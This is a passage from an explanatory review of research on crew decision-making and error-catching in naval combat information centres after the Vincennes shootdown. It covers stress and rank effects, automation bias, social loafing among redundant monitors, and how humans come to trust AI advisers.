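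How reports reach the leader also affects the leader's judgment. In *Decision Accuracy in Computer-Mediated Versus Face-to-Face Decision-Making Teams* (1998), 64 four-person teams worked for three hours on a computer simulation, in one room or over a network. Members who met in person were better informed and gave better recommendations, but leaders on the network were better at telling good advisers from bad ones.

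Tone of voice may explain why talking in person made it harder to tell strong advisers from weak ones. A confident manner may make a weak adviser persuasive, and a typed recommendation hides that manner. The experiment did not isolate tone, so this is a guess, but it fits the Vincennes, where the man reporting a descent was reportedly yelling. It would be a poor reason to replace voice nets with text, because talking in person improved the teams' decisions overall, though it would have improved them more if it had not also made the advisers harder to tell apart.

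### Facts that only one person knows

In these experiments each adviser has a defined job and knows which facts to ask for. In less organized discussions, groups often fail to share what their members know. Garold Stasser and William Titus showed this in 1985 with a design called a hidden profile, in which groups of students had to choose the best of several candidates for student-body president. Most groups chose the best candidate when every member had all the information, but most failed to choose him when the same information was divided so that each member had only part of what favored him.

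A hidden profile could arise in a CIC like this. Three operators all know that an aircraft took off from a military airfield and has not answered warnings. Only the first knows that it is climbing, only the second that it gave a civilian IFF code, and only the third that it is inside an airway. Each leans toward a fighter because each has two facts that suggest a fighter and one that suggests an airliner, although together they have three facts that suggest an airliner and two that suggest a fighter.

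They may never find this out, even if none of them is timid, partly because of chance. Suppose time is so limited that each operator has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact they know. A fact that all three know will come up unless all three leave it out, so its chance is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. A fact that only one of them knows has a 30% chance, so the chance that all three of the facts favoring an airliner come up is 0.3³, or less than 3%.

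People also seem to trust a fact more when others confirm it, and others can confirm it only if they already know it. Smith adds that electronic communication makes groups less likely to share what only one member knows. This agrees with the finding that teams on a network were less well informed.

The crew of the frigate Sides also faced a hidden profile in 1988, when nobody combined what the operators knew with what the captain knew. But a CIC is better protected than a student discussion group because its members have assigned duties. An operator assigned to report altitude does not need to wait for it to come up in conversation. Facts are more likely to go unshared when reporting them is nobody's job, or when the person responsible believes everybody has already heard them.

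### Rank under the threat of tear gas

According to an old idea, organizations centralize authority in a crisis. If crews do the same, juniors under stress should defer more to the leader, and the leader should listen less to them. Driskell and Salas (1991) tested this in *Group Decision Making Under Stress* with 78 men at a U.S. Navy technical school.

Each man worked with a partner on a television screen. The partner was really an actor on videotape, introduced either as Lieutenant Webster, who outranked the participant, or as Seaman Webster, whom the participant outranked. In the stressful half of the conditions, the experimenters said that a little tear gas would enter the room during the task and that only the participant's own final score would count for the team. The room had warning signs and vents, but the experimenters never released any gas.

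On each of 25 slides, participants judged which of two checkerboard patterns contained more white. Each man made a choice, saw his partner's, and then made a final decision. The experimenters arranged for the partner to disagree on most slides and chose patterns with no discernible right answer, so that rank would be the main basis for deciding whose choice to follow. They recorded how often each man kept his own choice, but the table shows how often he switched to his partner's.

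| | No stress | Stress |
|---|---|---|
| Partner outranked the participant | 43.0% | 58.9% |
| Participant outranked the partner | 26.7% | 40.5% |

As expected, lower-ranking men deferred more often than higher-ranking men. Stress made the lower-ranking men more deferential, as the centralization idea predicts, but it made the higher-ranking men more deferential by nearly as much. Higher-ranking men under stress deferred almost as often as lower-ranking men did in calm conditions.

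Driskell and Salas saw the leaders' openness as good news. They thought paying more attention to subordinates would probably do harm in very few real situations. It did harm in the Vincennes incident, three years before their article came out, when Golf Whiskey was too receptive.

The experiment suggests that stress can make a senior more likely to go along with a report he has received. Because the slides had no right answer, it can't distinguish healthy receptiveness from credulity. It also doesn't test whether juniors keep quiet, since the procedure automatically showed the participant every choice.

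Kamphuis (2010), in a presentation on military command teams, objected that tasks like judging which pattern has more white are easy to control but leave out most of the defining features of a team, such as members' dependence on one another. In a more demanding experiment, 27 three-person teams worked on a complex planning problem, and some were told that the oxygen level in the room might drop. Leaders under this threat became more controlling, and their teams held fewer discussions and coordinated and supported one another less.

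That looks like the centralization that Driskell and Salas failed to find, but the two results may be compatible. A stressed leader might give more weight to each report while running the team in a way that lets fewer reports arrive. This would be bad for air defense, since the few people whose reports arrived would have more influence than they deserved.

Stress also seems to turn people's attention toward their own work. Driskell, Salas and Johnston (1999), in *Does Stress Lead To A Loss Of Team Perspective?*, found that people under stress thought less in terms of the team and more in terms of themselves, and that teams with a weaker team perspective performed worse. When the researchers controlled for team perspective, stress had a much smaller effect on performance. This is consistent with stress doing much of its harm by weakening team perspective, but it doesn't prove it. The researchers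 varied stress but only measured perspective, so something else that stress affects could have lowered both perspective and performance.

In a dissertation on teams, Ellis (2003) found that stress interfered with passing information to the members who needed it and with getting it back from them later. Some of these effects were smaller in teams whose members had shared information beforehand.

A crew member can lose the team perspective even while working hard and not deferring to anyone. If the ship's air-warfare coordinator on the Vincennes was too absorbed in his console to check the airliner's altitude against what others were saying over the net, encouraging him to be more assertive would not have helped.

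### Juniors who say nothing

The best-known evidence that junior crew members hold back comes from airliners. Driskell and Salas describe a 1971 simulator study by Harper, Kidera and Cullen in which captains pretended to become partly incapacitated on final approach. In 25% of the simulated flights, the aircraft crashed because the first officer did not take control. Accident records also include cases in which a junior crew member had vital information but did not give it to the captain.

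The first officers in the simulator had to decide whether to take the controls from a captain, which is a more serious step than voicing a doubt. Some of them may have recognized the problem but waited too long. Still, the study shows that a junior who has the same instruments, and whose own life is apparently at stake, won't reliably override a senior who is visibly failing.

Some people in aviation wanted to train juniors to be more assertive. Driskell and Salas doubted that this would achieve much alone, because they thought juniors defer as a normal part of how ranked groups cooperate, not because they are unusually timid. They cited experiments by Irwin Katz on race relations, in which assertiveness training led lower-status members to participate somewhat more, but higher-status members reacted with considerable hostility because they thought the others were behaving inappropriately.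 In one flight crew, the captain told a copilot who had repeatedly offered advice to "just look out the damn window". Driskell and Salas concluded that training has to change the behavior of seniors as well.

The captain of the Vincennes acknowledged the warning of a "possible COMAIR" with a raised hand, and nobody followed it up. This failure supports the findings above. When a senior responds to a doubt with a question, such as "What altitude did you see, and where?", the answer can be checked.

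Doubts also deserve only limited weight. Suppose, for illustration, that a crew is about to fire at 1,000 targets, 10 of which are friendly or civilian. A junior officer doubts eight of those 10, but also doubts one in 10 of the 990 real threats. The captain will hear 107 doubts, and 99 of them will be mistaken. Holding fire at every doubt would soon lose the ship, but ignoring doubts because they are usually wrong would destroy all 10 friendly or civilian targets. A sensible captain would treat a doubt as a reason to look again for a few seconds, if the crew has the time.

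Matusik, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *The Highs and Lows of Hierarchy in Multiteam Systems*, argue that hierarchy both helps and hinders systems made up of several teams, and that researchers have mostly assumed it helps. A Patriot battery and its battalion form such a system, as do a cruiser and its carrier group.

### From student teams to a combat crew

The directions of these effects seem more trustworthy than their sizes when applied to a CIC. People defer to rank in many settings, and in both the Swedish and American experiments, leaders had trouble adjusting their trust to an adviser's real accuracy. Naval officers probably show both tendencies, but a captain should not be expected to give way in 41% of his disagreements with subordinates.

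The stress was mild compared with combat. Driskell and Salas's volunteers expected a few unpleasant minutes of tear gas, which they had probably experienced in training, while the Vincennes crew expected an attack. More fear could strengthen the same effects or produce different ones. Driskell and Salas also noted that doing well on the slides would not have removed the threat of tear gas, whereas a crew's decision in combat is supposed to remove the threat. Driskell and Salas did not know whether people would respond differently in that situation.

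Team size may also matter. The researchers suggested that a leader with many sources of information might respond to stress by relying on a few trusted subordinates, while a leader with a single partner has nobody else to consult. Captain Rogers relied on a few trusted subordinates, but he had organized his CIC that way before the battle, so stress that day can't have been the reason.

The students also differed from real crews in their training and working conditions. In Hedlund's study, they practiced on three aircraft and then had to make a decision about each of 33 more in a row. They typed their messages and had no other battle to fight at the same time. An operator at sea has far more skill, but may watch hundreds of harmless aircraft before one that matters, and may have to report it over a net on which several people are talking.

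The naval task does not reproduce the fault that mattered most on the Vincennes, because its leader cannot interpret the raw facts and must depend on the advisers. Golf Whiskey could interpret an altitude and had one in front of him, but he did not look. To learn why, an experimenter would have to give the leader a display with the correct figure, have a trusted subordinate confidently report a different one, and record whether the leader checks.

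## Experiments on whether a second person catches an automation error

Psychologists have run experiments close to that test, with a machine in place of the trusted subordinate. A computer displays a false message while the correct reading is on the same screen, and the experimenters record whether anyone checks the message against the reading. Some of these experiments compare one person with two, to see whether one operator will catch a mistake that the other has missed.

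An *omission error* occurs when people miss a problem because an automated aid did not alert them to it. A *commission error* occurs when they follow the aid's recommendation without checking it, or despite contrary readings from other instruments. The Patriot crews of 2003 made commission errors when they trusted displays that labeled friendly aircraft as missiles.

### Pairs and individuals in a simulated cockpit

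*Automation*, the psychologist Linda Skitka's report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, describes an experiment with 144 students. Forty-eight worked alone and the rest formed 48 pairs. Each crew completed four simulated flights. The pilot kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever the aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when a gauge entered its red zone. An automatic aid announced these events and recommended a response.

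Skitka told the students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and that the map and gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events and gave six instructions that the map or gauges contradicted. In the pairs, both members were responsible for watching the instruments, but only the pilot could press the buttons. The co-pilot also did multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work.

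*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reported that pairs made no fewer omission or commission errors than individuals. The average crew made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors, out of six possible of each type.

The average crew missed 31% of the six unannounced events. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss only about 10%, or 0.6 events. The experiment compared 48 pairs with 48 individuals, so it would almost certainly have detected a difference that large, but it could easily have missed an improvement of half an error.

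Skitka also varied what the students learned before they started.

| Instructions | Mean commission errors out of 6 |
|---|---|
| You can check the aid against the map and gauges | 3.84 |
| You must check it | 3.31 |
| You must check it, and here are the errors people make with such aids | 2.59 |

Only the students who learned about the errors did significantly better than the others, and they still followed more than two in five of the false instructions. Adding the word "Verify" to every message had no effect, and none of the instructions reduced omission errors. A standing order to confirm important reports, like the one Admiral Crowe wanted after the Vincennes shootdown, may therefore achieve little unless the crew also knows how such checks fail.

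To find out why people obey a false message, Skitka gave another 70 students a written scenario in which a computer and the engine gauges disagreed about which engine to shut down. The students knew how reliable each source was, and on average they followed the more reliable one, with no preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people who make commission errors mostly fail to look at the other instruments, rather than looking at them and dismissing what they see.

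If that is right, a second person should help a great deal, because only one of the two has to look. But a co-pilot who noticed a fault also had to tell the pilot, and the pilot had to accept the correction. Skitka's team counted only the crew's final responses, so the experiment can't show whether the co-pilots missed the faults or noticed them and failed to change what the pilots did.

A companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center put pilots in two-person crews, and they made the same kinds of error. According to Skitka, the study had no pilots working alone for comparison. A 2001 article on aircrews by Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues probably reports this study. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (2016), cite the article as further evidence that teams have no obvious advantage over individuals. If the article does report the Ames study, it shows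 that trained pilots make these errors too, but not whether a second pilot reduces them.

### The arithmetic of a second monitor

Engineers add spare components because independent failures rarely coincide. If one component fails one time in 10, two independent ones both fail one time in 100. Likewise, two operators who each miss 10% of faults will both miss only 1%, but only if neither changes their behavior because of the other.

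| Two operators who would each miss 10% of faults alone | Faults that both miss |
|---|---|
| They check independently and as carefully as before | 1% |
| Each catches 15% fewer faults because the other is there | 5.5% |
| One copies the other half the time | 5.5% |
| Each relaxes until they miss 32% | 10% |
| One always copies the other | 10% |

In the second row, each operator's detection rate falls from 90% to 76.5%, so each misses 23.5% of faults and the pair misses about 5.5% (0.235 × 0.235). The pair still does better than one person working alone, but by only half the expected margin. The gain disappears when each operator misses about three times as many faults as before.

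Copying has the same effect even when the person being copied works just as hard. The pair's second report then depends on the first.

Larger crews don't necessarily solve the problem. Cymek and colleagues cite a calculation by Scott Sagan, who studied security at nuclear facilities. Sagan assumed that each added person would make the individual members about 15% less reliable. Under that assumption, a crew of two or three would still be more reliable than one person, but a large enough crew would be less reliable.

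A second checker can also stop an engagement that should go ahead. If two operators each independently doubt 10% of real threats, at least one will doubt 19% of them. A crew that holds fire whenever either operator objects will therefore avoid more mistaken shootdowns but let more real attacks through than a single operator would.

### How often partners check

Cymek and colleagues measured how much effort people put into checking when they share the job. Thirty-six participants, nearly all students, ran a simulated chemical plant for about 48 minutes. They ordered chemicals, exchanged coolant and supervised an automatic system that diagnosed the state of a series of reaction chambers. To verify a diagnosis, a participant had to click two buttons and look at the raw data behind each. Participants who did not start within five seconds could no longer check that diagnosis.

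Some participants worked alone on all three tasks. The others learned that the person at the next workstation was supervising the same automatic system, and that only the team's result would count. A wall separated the partners, who were not allowed to talk, and neither would learn of a fault the other had found. Because they could not copy or persuade each other, the experiment tested only how knowing they had a partner affected their effort.

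Each participant saw 144 diagnoses. The last row of the table is a calculation, not a result.

| Who checked | Fully checked | Not fully checked |
|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 112 | 32 |
| One member of a pair | 85 | 59 |
| The two members of a pair combined | 125 | 19 |
| Two independent people, each checking as often as someone working alone | 137 | 7 |

People with a partner checked about a quarter less than people working alone. Psychologists call this *social loafing*, the tendency to put in less effort when working in a group. The pair's combined total was not significantly higher than the individual total, so Cymek and colleagues concluded that loafing had fully canceled the benefit of a second person.

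Their figures don't justify such a firm conclusion. The pairs checked 13 more diagnoses than the individuals, about half of the 25 extra checks that two equally diligent people would have made. With so few participants, the published statistics are consistent with anything from six fewer checks to 31 more. There is good evidence that people made less effort in pairs, but the experiment was too small to show whether pairing still had any benefit.

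The change over time is more worrying for a crew on a long watch. For about the first eight minutes, the pairs together checked more than the individuals. Then people working alone began to check more often and people with partners slightly less often, until the pairs together checked only a little more than the individuals. The experiment lasted 48 minutes, so it can't show how checking would change over several hours.

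Cymek and colleagues report on two earlier experiments that used a similar task, one by Domeinski and colleagues (2007) and one by Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), which had 46 participants. In these experiments, too, people who believed they had a partner checked less and were more likely to miss faults that the automation did not announce. But people working alone performed so close to the maximum that neither experiment could properly test whether a pair would do better.

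In the 2016 experiment the automation never failed, so Cymek and colleagues could count neglected checks but not missed failures. *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) describes two further experiments that did include failures. Participants who shared the monitoring found 25% fewer failures than those who worked alone, and even the combined results of two partners were no better than one person's.

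If two people would each find 90% of failures alone, a 25% drop in each person's detection rate is about enough to cancel the benefit of working together. Each would then find 67.5% of failures and miss 32.5%, so both would miss between 10% and 11%, about as many as one person working alone. The 90% is only an illustration, and people who found fewer failures to begin with would keep some benefit from having a partner.

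Other participants in the 2018 experiments also had a partner but expected feedback on their own performance afterwards. They checked about as often as people working alone and found about as many failures, and their teams did better than individuals. This is better evidence about the cause than the earlier comparisons, because both groups had partners but differed in whether they expected to be assessed individually. A second monitor can evidently help if that person expects to be held accountable for missed failures.

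Reducing effort can be reasonable, because one careful person is enough to verify a diagnosis and a second identical check is usually wasted. The partners also had other work to do. If they had been able to talk, they could have divided the diagnoses between them. The danger is that both check less without knowing which checks the other has skipped. On the Vincennes, all three people in air alley could read the airliner's altitude. Unless one of them had the job of rereading it before the captain fired, each could reasonably assume that somebody else was watching it.

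In all these experiments, the data needed for a check were correct and available on the screen. A second person who looks at a false missile symbol in a Patriot shelter may have no such data, which is an important limit on the comparison with air defense.

### Trust that passes from one teammate to another

Making people look more often should mean they miss fewer faults. It may not help someone who notices something wrong but defers to a confident colleague, or who never looks because the colleague vouches for the machine. To study this kind of influence, researchers have to let team members communicate.

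*Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) found that groups relied on an AI model more than individuals did, whether its recommendation was right or wrong, so discussing a computer's advice does not necessarily make people more skeptical of it. Groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong recommendation, which suggests that discussion strengthened their objections once they had made them. The comparison alone does not show whether a persuasive member led the others to accept the AI's advice or whether each was already inclined to accept it.

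*You, Me, and the AI* (2025) deals more directly with influence between team members. In an online experiment, people's judgments of an AI teammate depended strongly on how trustworthy a human teammate considered it. In a second study, which observed behavior with money at stake, participants tended to trust the AI if their teammate did. In both studies, the relationship disappeared when people considered the human teammate less trustworthy. The online experiment is stronger evidence of influence, because two people who observe the same machine may come to trust it independently.

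The false report of a descent spread similarly on the Vincennes, where Golf Whiskey relied on the operators and Captain Rogers relied on Golf Whiskey. Trusting a colleague is often a sensible shortcut, but an honest, competent colleague may have no better information about a particular machine than anyone else.

Duan, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the processes of trust and distrust contagion in Human–AI Teams*, interviewed 36 people who had each worked in a three-member team of humans and AI, and found that a trustworthy teammate could spread either trust or distrust in an AI. Interviews can show how people explain a change of mind, but people may not know what caused it.

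Duan and colleagues studied linked teams, an arrangement somewhat like a Patriot battery and its neighbors, in an experiment with 40 participants. Each team had two people and an AI, and two teams at different places in the United States ran a simulated reconnaissance mission with remotely piloted aircraft. Distrust of the AI spread more easily than trust, both within a team and between teams. Within a team, people formed their opinions by working with the AI themselves, while distrust between teams was more likely to spread by word of mouth. Participants also favored members of their own team when deciding whom to trust.

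Forty people make only ten such pairs of teams, so the experiment needs repeating. If the result holds, a crew that hears about false alarms elsewhere could lose confidence in its own equipment without seeing it fail. That might have helped some Patriot crews in 2003, whose trust in the system was unwarranted. But it could also make a crew ignore a working system and miss a real missile. Batteries would help each other more by describing the conditions under which a false track appeared than by reporting only that the system was unreliable.

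These studies mostly concern trust, which is only one factor in a wrong decision. A person can follow a machine they distrust because there is no time to check it, or check one they trust because the procedure requires it. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024), teams trusted an unhelpful AI assistant less than a helpful one, but the unhelpful assistant still drew their attention to the things it mentioned and affected the words they used. A CIC crew could therefore start using a label suggested by software, such as "fighter", even if nobody had much confidence in the software.

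### AI as an additional checker

A machine used in place of a second person does not get bored, but the human checking the same display may still relax. In *Lean back or lean in* (2023), researchers in Berlin had people look for defects alongside a robot. According to IFLScience, people working with the robot detected fewer defects over about 90 minutes. The drop came toward the end, after they had seen that the robot had flagged several errors. The researchers suggested that participants were looking at the items without properly taking them in. If operators do the same, a log showing that an operator called up an altitude would not prove that the operator had noticed it was rising.

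*AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) tested AI advisers with teams playing a question-answering game. Each team had access to two AI systems and could keep its own answer or adopt theirs. Teams that were initially right switched to a wrong AI answer 1.7% of the time, but this rose to more than 10% when both systems gave the same wrong answer. When both systems gave the correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with an average of 68%.

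The teams were thus treating agreement between the two systems as evidence, which is reasonable if the systems tend to make different mistakes. But systems trained on much the same data may make the same mistakes. A CIC crew with two AI checkers could then believe it had a second opinion when the second checker added little independent evidence.

Agreement did more harm when a team was already wrong. If one AI system confirmed the team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct advice 64.5% of the time. A captain who believes an aircraft is hostile might similarly dismiss an adviser who disagrees if another adviser agrees. The coherence of the reasoning in an AI's explanation helped predict whether the AI was right, but people relied more on superficial features such as quotations.

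Another approach is to have an AI argue against whatever the group is about to decide. People do this badly when a leader assigns them to play devil's advocate, because they struggle to argue for things they don't believe, according to *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026). That paper also summarizes *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, an experiment by Chiang, Lu and colleagues in which a language model played devil's advocate for groups making predictions about risk. The model could improve their decisions under the right conditions.

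Quiz teams and groups discussing a prediction are not under attack, and a wrong answer has minor consequences. A crew with less than a minute to decide needs objections that are short and easy to check. An adviser that objects to every decision provides no evidence about whether a particular aircraft is a fighter or an airliner. It can still be useful if it prompts someone to reread the altitude, but a crew that hears the same objection before every launch may soon stop checking it.

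## Observation and recordings of crews at work

In the chemical-plant experiment by Cymek and colleagues, a wall separated the partners, so neither could hear the other make a mistake. Crew members on a warship sit close together or share voice nets, so they can correct one another as they work. Researchers have watched and recorded such teams at work and in exercises, where most errors never lead to an inquiry.

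### Errors that navigation teams caught

Hutchins, whose simulated crews agreed too readily when they communicated constantly, had also observed real crews. In 1980 he boarded a Navy ship to study the operators of its steam plant, but became more interested in the navigation team on the bridge. He began studying such teams at sea in 1984.

When a ship enters port, navigation can be too much work for one person, so a team divides it. Observers sight landmarks through a telescope and report the bearing, or direction, of each as three digits. A plotter draws a line on the chart for each bearing. Two lines are enough to fix the ship's position, but the team always uses three, which form a small triangle. A wrong bearing makes the triangle larger.

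Seifert and Hutchins (1989) reported in *Learning from Error* that the teams they observed on several ships made errors at surprisingly high rates. Team members caught and corrected virtually all of them, so someone who saw only the final positions would not have suspected how many there had been. The study gives no counts, so these teams cannot be compared with a CIC crew.

The third line works as a check because it comes from a separate reading, and the plotter can't finish the job without seeing the triangle the three lines form. A CIC crew can make a similar check by comparing an aircraft's radar altitude with its Mode C reply, but someone has to decide to do it.

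Team members also caught errors by watching and overhearing one another. To catch an error this way, a person must be able to see or hear it, have attention to spare and know enough to recognize that something is wrong. Navigation teams had this knowledge because sailors start by taking bearings and later move on to plotting them, so the person who receives a bearing has usually done the sender's job.

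In one case, a novice had to work out how far west the ship could go and still return to harbor by 1600. It was noon, and the ship was already west of the harbor. He marked a point four hours' travel from the harbor entrance, but didn't allow for the time needed to get there. A more experienced quartermaster who was watching pointed out the mistake. The right method is to take the four hours available, subtract the time needed to return from the present position, and continue west for half of what remains. If the ship was one hour from the harbor, it could continue west for another hour and a half.

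Some ships also had an evaluator, a qualified navigator who did none of the calculations and only checked them. An evaluator has attention to spare, as Montford did on the Vincennes, but unlike Montford he also has the job of objecting. However, the team loses a person who could have shared the work, and it finds some errors later than if the people calculating had caught them.

The bearing observers often missed errors they could have recognized, because they read digits off a scale without thinking about the direction the digits stood for. Seifert and Hutchins suggested showing them the full compass circle as a reminder, but warned that an observer who knows what bearing is plausible may read the number he expects. An observer who ignores the meaning of the digits passes on more absurd readings, but his readings don't depend on what everyone else believes. The same tradeoff arises in a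 CIC, where an operator who knows that the captain suspects an F-14 can better judge which figures matter but is also more likely to misread them.

### Having the bubble

Navy crews say someone "has the bubble" when that person holds the whole tactical picture in mind, including where the aircraft are, what the sensors show and which weapons are ready. The picture is hard to build and easily lost, and by custom anyone who loses it says so aloud so that somebody else can take over.

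The custom lets a senior officer admit confusion before it does harm, but the officer has to notice the confusion first. A person whose picture is false but consistent does not feel lost. Golf Whiskey had a clear picture of an attacking F-14 and so had no confusion to announce. The crew of the Gettysburg likewise had a simple picture in which every friendly aircraft had landed.

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) studied flight operations on aircraft carriers. At the time, most research predicted that such complex, hazardous organizations would eventually fail spectacularly. On paper, a carrier has a steep hierarchy and clear chains of command. Rochlin and colleagues had expected constant formal orders and were surprised by how flexibly the crew worked from day to day.

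Carrier crews talk and verify over several channels at once. Rochlin observed that experienced people "monitor for deviations" in this talk more than they listen to it, reacting to almost anything that doesn't fit their expectations. This lets them follow far more speech than they could attend to word by word. But people monitoring this way have little reason to react to a false report that fits a false expectation. On the Vincennes, reports of a descent matched what the crew expected of an attacking fighter.

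### Who may listen and who may speak

Rochlin's remark appears in *Voice Loops as Cooperative Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (Watts, Woods and colleagues, 1996). Flight controllers have a problem of shared attention similar to that of combat crews, though they face no enemy. The researchers, two of whom were flight controllers, spent more than 130 hours observing 27 simulated shuttle missions and also observed parts of four real ones.

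Each controller was responsible for one of the shuttle's systems and typically followed at least four audio circuits, or loops, at once. Nearly everyone heard the loop to the astronauts, but only one person on the ground spoke on it. Controllers used the flight director's loop only for brief reports on important matters and discussed the details with their support staff on separate loops.

In one case, the controller for mechanical systems saw her data change abruptly. While she discussed the figures with her staff, she listened to the astronauts and the flight director for signs of trouble elsewhere. Then she heard the electrical controller tell the flight director that part of the power supply had failed, which could explain her readings. The electrical controller may not have known that she needed this information.

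NASA's mission control let many people listen to a circuit but only a few speak on it. On the Vincennes, the extra stations that joined net 15/16 could talk as well as listen. A warship could apply NASA's rule to most stations on the captain's net, but the rule might also have silenced an operator with a correction. It would need an exception for anyone who believes the crew is about to make a serious mistake.

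Restricting who speaks does not stop people from passing on conclusions without the evidence. Controllers told the flight director that a fuel line had frozen, but not the temperature and pressure readings that led them to think so. Each controller did have support staff in another room who saw the same data in more detail and could question the inference, whereas a Patriot shelter has no second room of specialists. Watts and colleagues set out to explain why the voice loops worked, and did not count how often an overheard report misled somebody.

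### Seven hours of net 15

In early 1992 the Navy recorded net 15 on the Arleigh Burke, the first of a new class of Aegis destroyers, while testing whether the ship was ready for combat. The crew faced simulated attacks by up to about 50 aircraft and fired real missiles at drones. In a master's thesis, *DDG 51 Operational Evaluation*, Conlon (1992) analyzed the lengths of 2,764 transmissions from about seven hours of recordings. The rates per minute in the table are calculated from Conlon's totals.

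| | No raid | Aircraft raids, simulated firing | Live missile firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmissions per minute | 4.1 | 6.8 | 8.0 |
| Average length | 2.92 seconds | 2.73 seconds | 2.54 seconds |
| Share of time with someone speaking | 20% | 31% | 34% |

As the work became more demanding, the crew spoke about twice as often but in slightly shorter bursts. However, the captain was present throughout the live firings but not the other exercises, and people may speak more briefly in front of him. Conlon also left out the two longest transmissions from the live firings, which concerned range safety. Including them would raise the average length of a live-firing transmission to about 2.62 seconds, still shorter than in the quiet periods. All the recordings come from one ship, so another crew might react differently.

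Even during the live firings, the net was silent two-thirds of the time. That is an average over exercises of about 40 minutes, so the net could still have been full during the one minute when a captain had to decide. The Navy laboratory that assessed stress during the trials found no overt signs of excessive workload, only short periods of high intensity.

Speaking briefly frees the net for others but leaves less time to give evidence. At an ordinary speaking pace, 2.5 seconds is about six words. "Track 4131, altitude 12,000, climbing" is nine words if the speaker gives the track number digit by digit, and repeating it back doubles the time. Conlon measured only how long people spoke, so the recorded reports could have been efficient, or they could have left out what a listener needed to check them.

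How much a team talks is a poor guide to how well it is doing. *Relationships Between Communication Variables and Scores in Team Training Exercises* (Lahey and Slough, 1982) compared how much Navy teams talked with the grades their instructors gave them, and found few links on the internal circuits.

In combat information center conversations recorded during Navy team training, speakers used military terms in their official sense only 57% of the time, and this changed little during training. The Navy has these terms to keep messages short and exact, but turns that contained them were wordier than other turns and broke the prescribed format more often. The terms may not have caused this, since people probably use them most when they have something complicated to report.

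A crew whose members all misuse a term in the same way can still understand one another. The danger is greater when a newcomer or another ship joins the net. Crews may also be unaware that they are misusing terms, because comments in the debriefings did not match the behavior on the recordings. Training that relies on what people remember saying will therefore miss some of this misuse.

Software could do some of the classifying. Goodwin (2024) describes Army tools that transcribe recordings of small units and then classify the messages. Good average accuracy would not be enough for air defense, because a program that gets 95% of spoken digits right will get all four digits of a track number right only about 81% of the time, if its errors are independent.

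### Several voices at once

Senior people in a CIC often follow more than one net. Suppose an officer monitors four nets, each as busy as the one Conlon studied, and when people talk on one net doesn't depend on talk on the others. Two or more people would then be talking at once 18% of the time with no raid and 42% of the time during live firing. The true overlap is probably greater, because one event can set off talk on every net.

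Navies would like to run ships with fewer people, but each person would then have more voice nets to follow. *Facilitating the watchstander's voice communications task in future Navy operations* (Brock, Wasylyshyn et al., 2011) cites Navy research that found this to be an "uncompromising empirical barrier" to smaller CIC crews. Making the voices seem to come from different directions improves performance, but people still do significantly worse when several channels are active at once.

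The Naval Research Laboratory tried a different remedy, a system that stores incoming messages, speeds them up and plays them one at a time. *Evaluating listeners’ attention to and comprehension of serialy interleaved, rate-accelerated speech* reports that this produced large and significant improvements over listening to several people at once at normal speed. Listeners evidently miss more when voices overlap than when they are sped up, at least at the speeds tested.

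The saving would delay some messages. Four nets at the live-firing level would produce about 82 seconds of speech every minute, so the system would have to play messages at least 1.36 times as fast as normal to keep up. Even at that speed, messages would queue during a burst, and a correction waiting behind others could reach the captain too late.

Stored messages also make it harder for crew members to correct mistakes they overhear. If two officers have different queues, one may hear a report while the other is still hearing something older, so neither can be sure what the other already knows. A crew could let urgent messages skip the queue, but somebody would have to recognize which ones are urgent, and a false report of a diving fighter would also go to the front.

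### Typing instead of talking

Crews can also send reports by text chat. Several people can type at once without drowning one another out, and somebody who was busy can read the messages later. The written record makes dependent reports easier to spot. If one operator writes "F-14" and two others write it after him, the captain can see who wrote it first and ask what the other two had checked.

The reader of a typed report has to look away from the radar picture, and the sender cannot tell whether anyone has read the report. Unless the crew requires a reply, it could be missed, like the button press on the Gettysburg that Kevin Eyer's informants described.

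In the laboratory comparison, teams in one room and teams on a network each had advantages, but they had three hours, so the results are only a rough guide to a fight that lasts minutes.

Text seems best suited to facts that stay true for a while and that several people need, such as a changed track number or a recurring IFF fault. It seems less suited to an altitude that changes every few seconds, because the figure may be out of date by the time someone reads it, and a column of old altitudes makes it easy to pick the wrong one.

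### Rare mistakes and unspoken doubts

The finding that navigation teams caught virtually all their errors covers only errors that a team member or an observer noticed. This may not matter much in navigation, because the crew of a ship in the wrong place soon sees that the coast doesn't match the chart, but a CIC crew has no such check on an aircraft that has flown past.

Serious failures are also too rare to observe directly. If a crew had one every 1,000 hours on average, a researcher who watched for 130 hours would have an 88% chance of seeing none. Exercises can simulate more dangerous situations, but the crew is not in real danger. Conlon quotes the Pentagon's head of operational testing, who told Congress in 1988 that a safe test was unlikely to put operators under the same stress as combat. The Arleigh Burke's crew could also work out which direction the drones would come from, because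 they knew the boundaries of the missile test range.

A crew that performs well under observation may not do so on another day. The submarine USS Greeneville struck a Japanese fishing boat in 2001 after a sonar operator and a technician did not question their captain, although their jobs required them to. APSF (2003), a patient-safety newsletter, describes the crew as changing from a highly reliable organization to an unreliable one within hours.

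When a crew member fails to speak up, a recording can't show whether he saw the danger and kept quiet or never saw it. Commander Carlson's unspoken doubts on the Sides, for example, would not have been recorded on a voice net. In a simulator, researchers can stop the exercise before the captain decides and have each person write down what they think the aircraft is, whether it is climbing, and how they know.

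## Training experiments that followed the Vincennes

After the Vincennes shootdown, Fogarty recommended research on stress in CIC crews. In about 1990, the Office of Naval Technology began to fund the Tactical Decision Making Under Stress program (TADMUS). The U.S. Navy built a simulator for the program so that researchers could present several crews with the same ambiguous aircraft, record everything they said, and train some crews but not others. Two Navy laboratories led the work. The one in San Diego studied how captains make decisions and designed displays for them, and the one in Orlando designed training.

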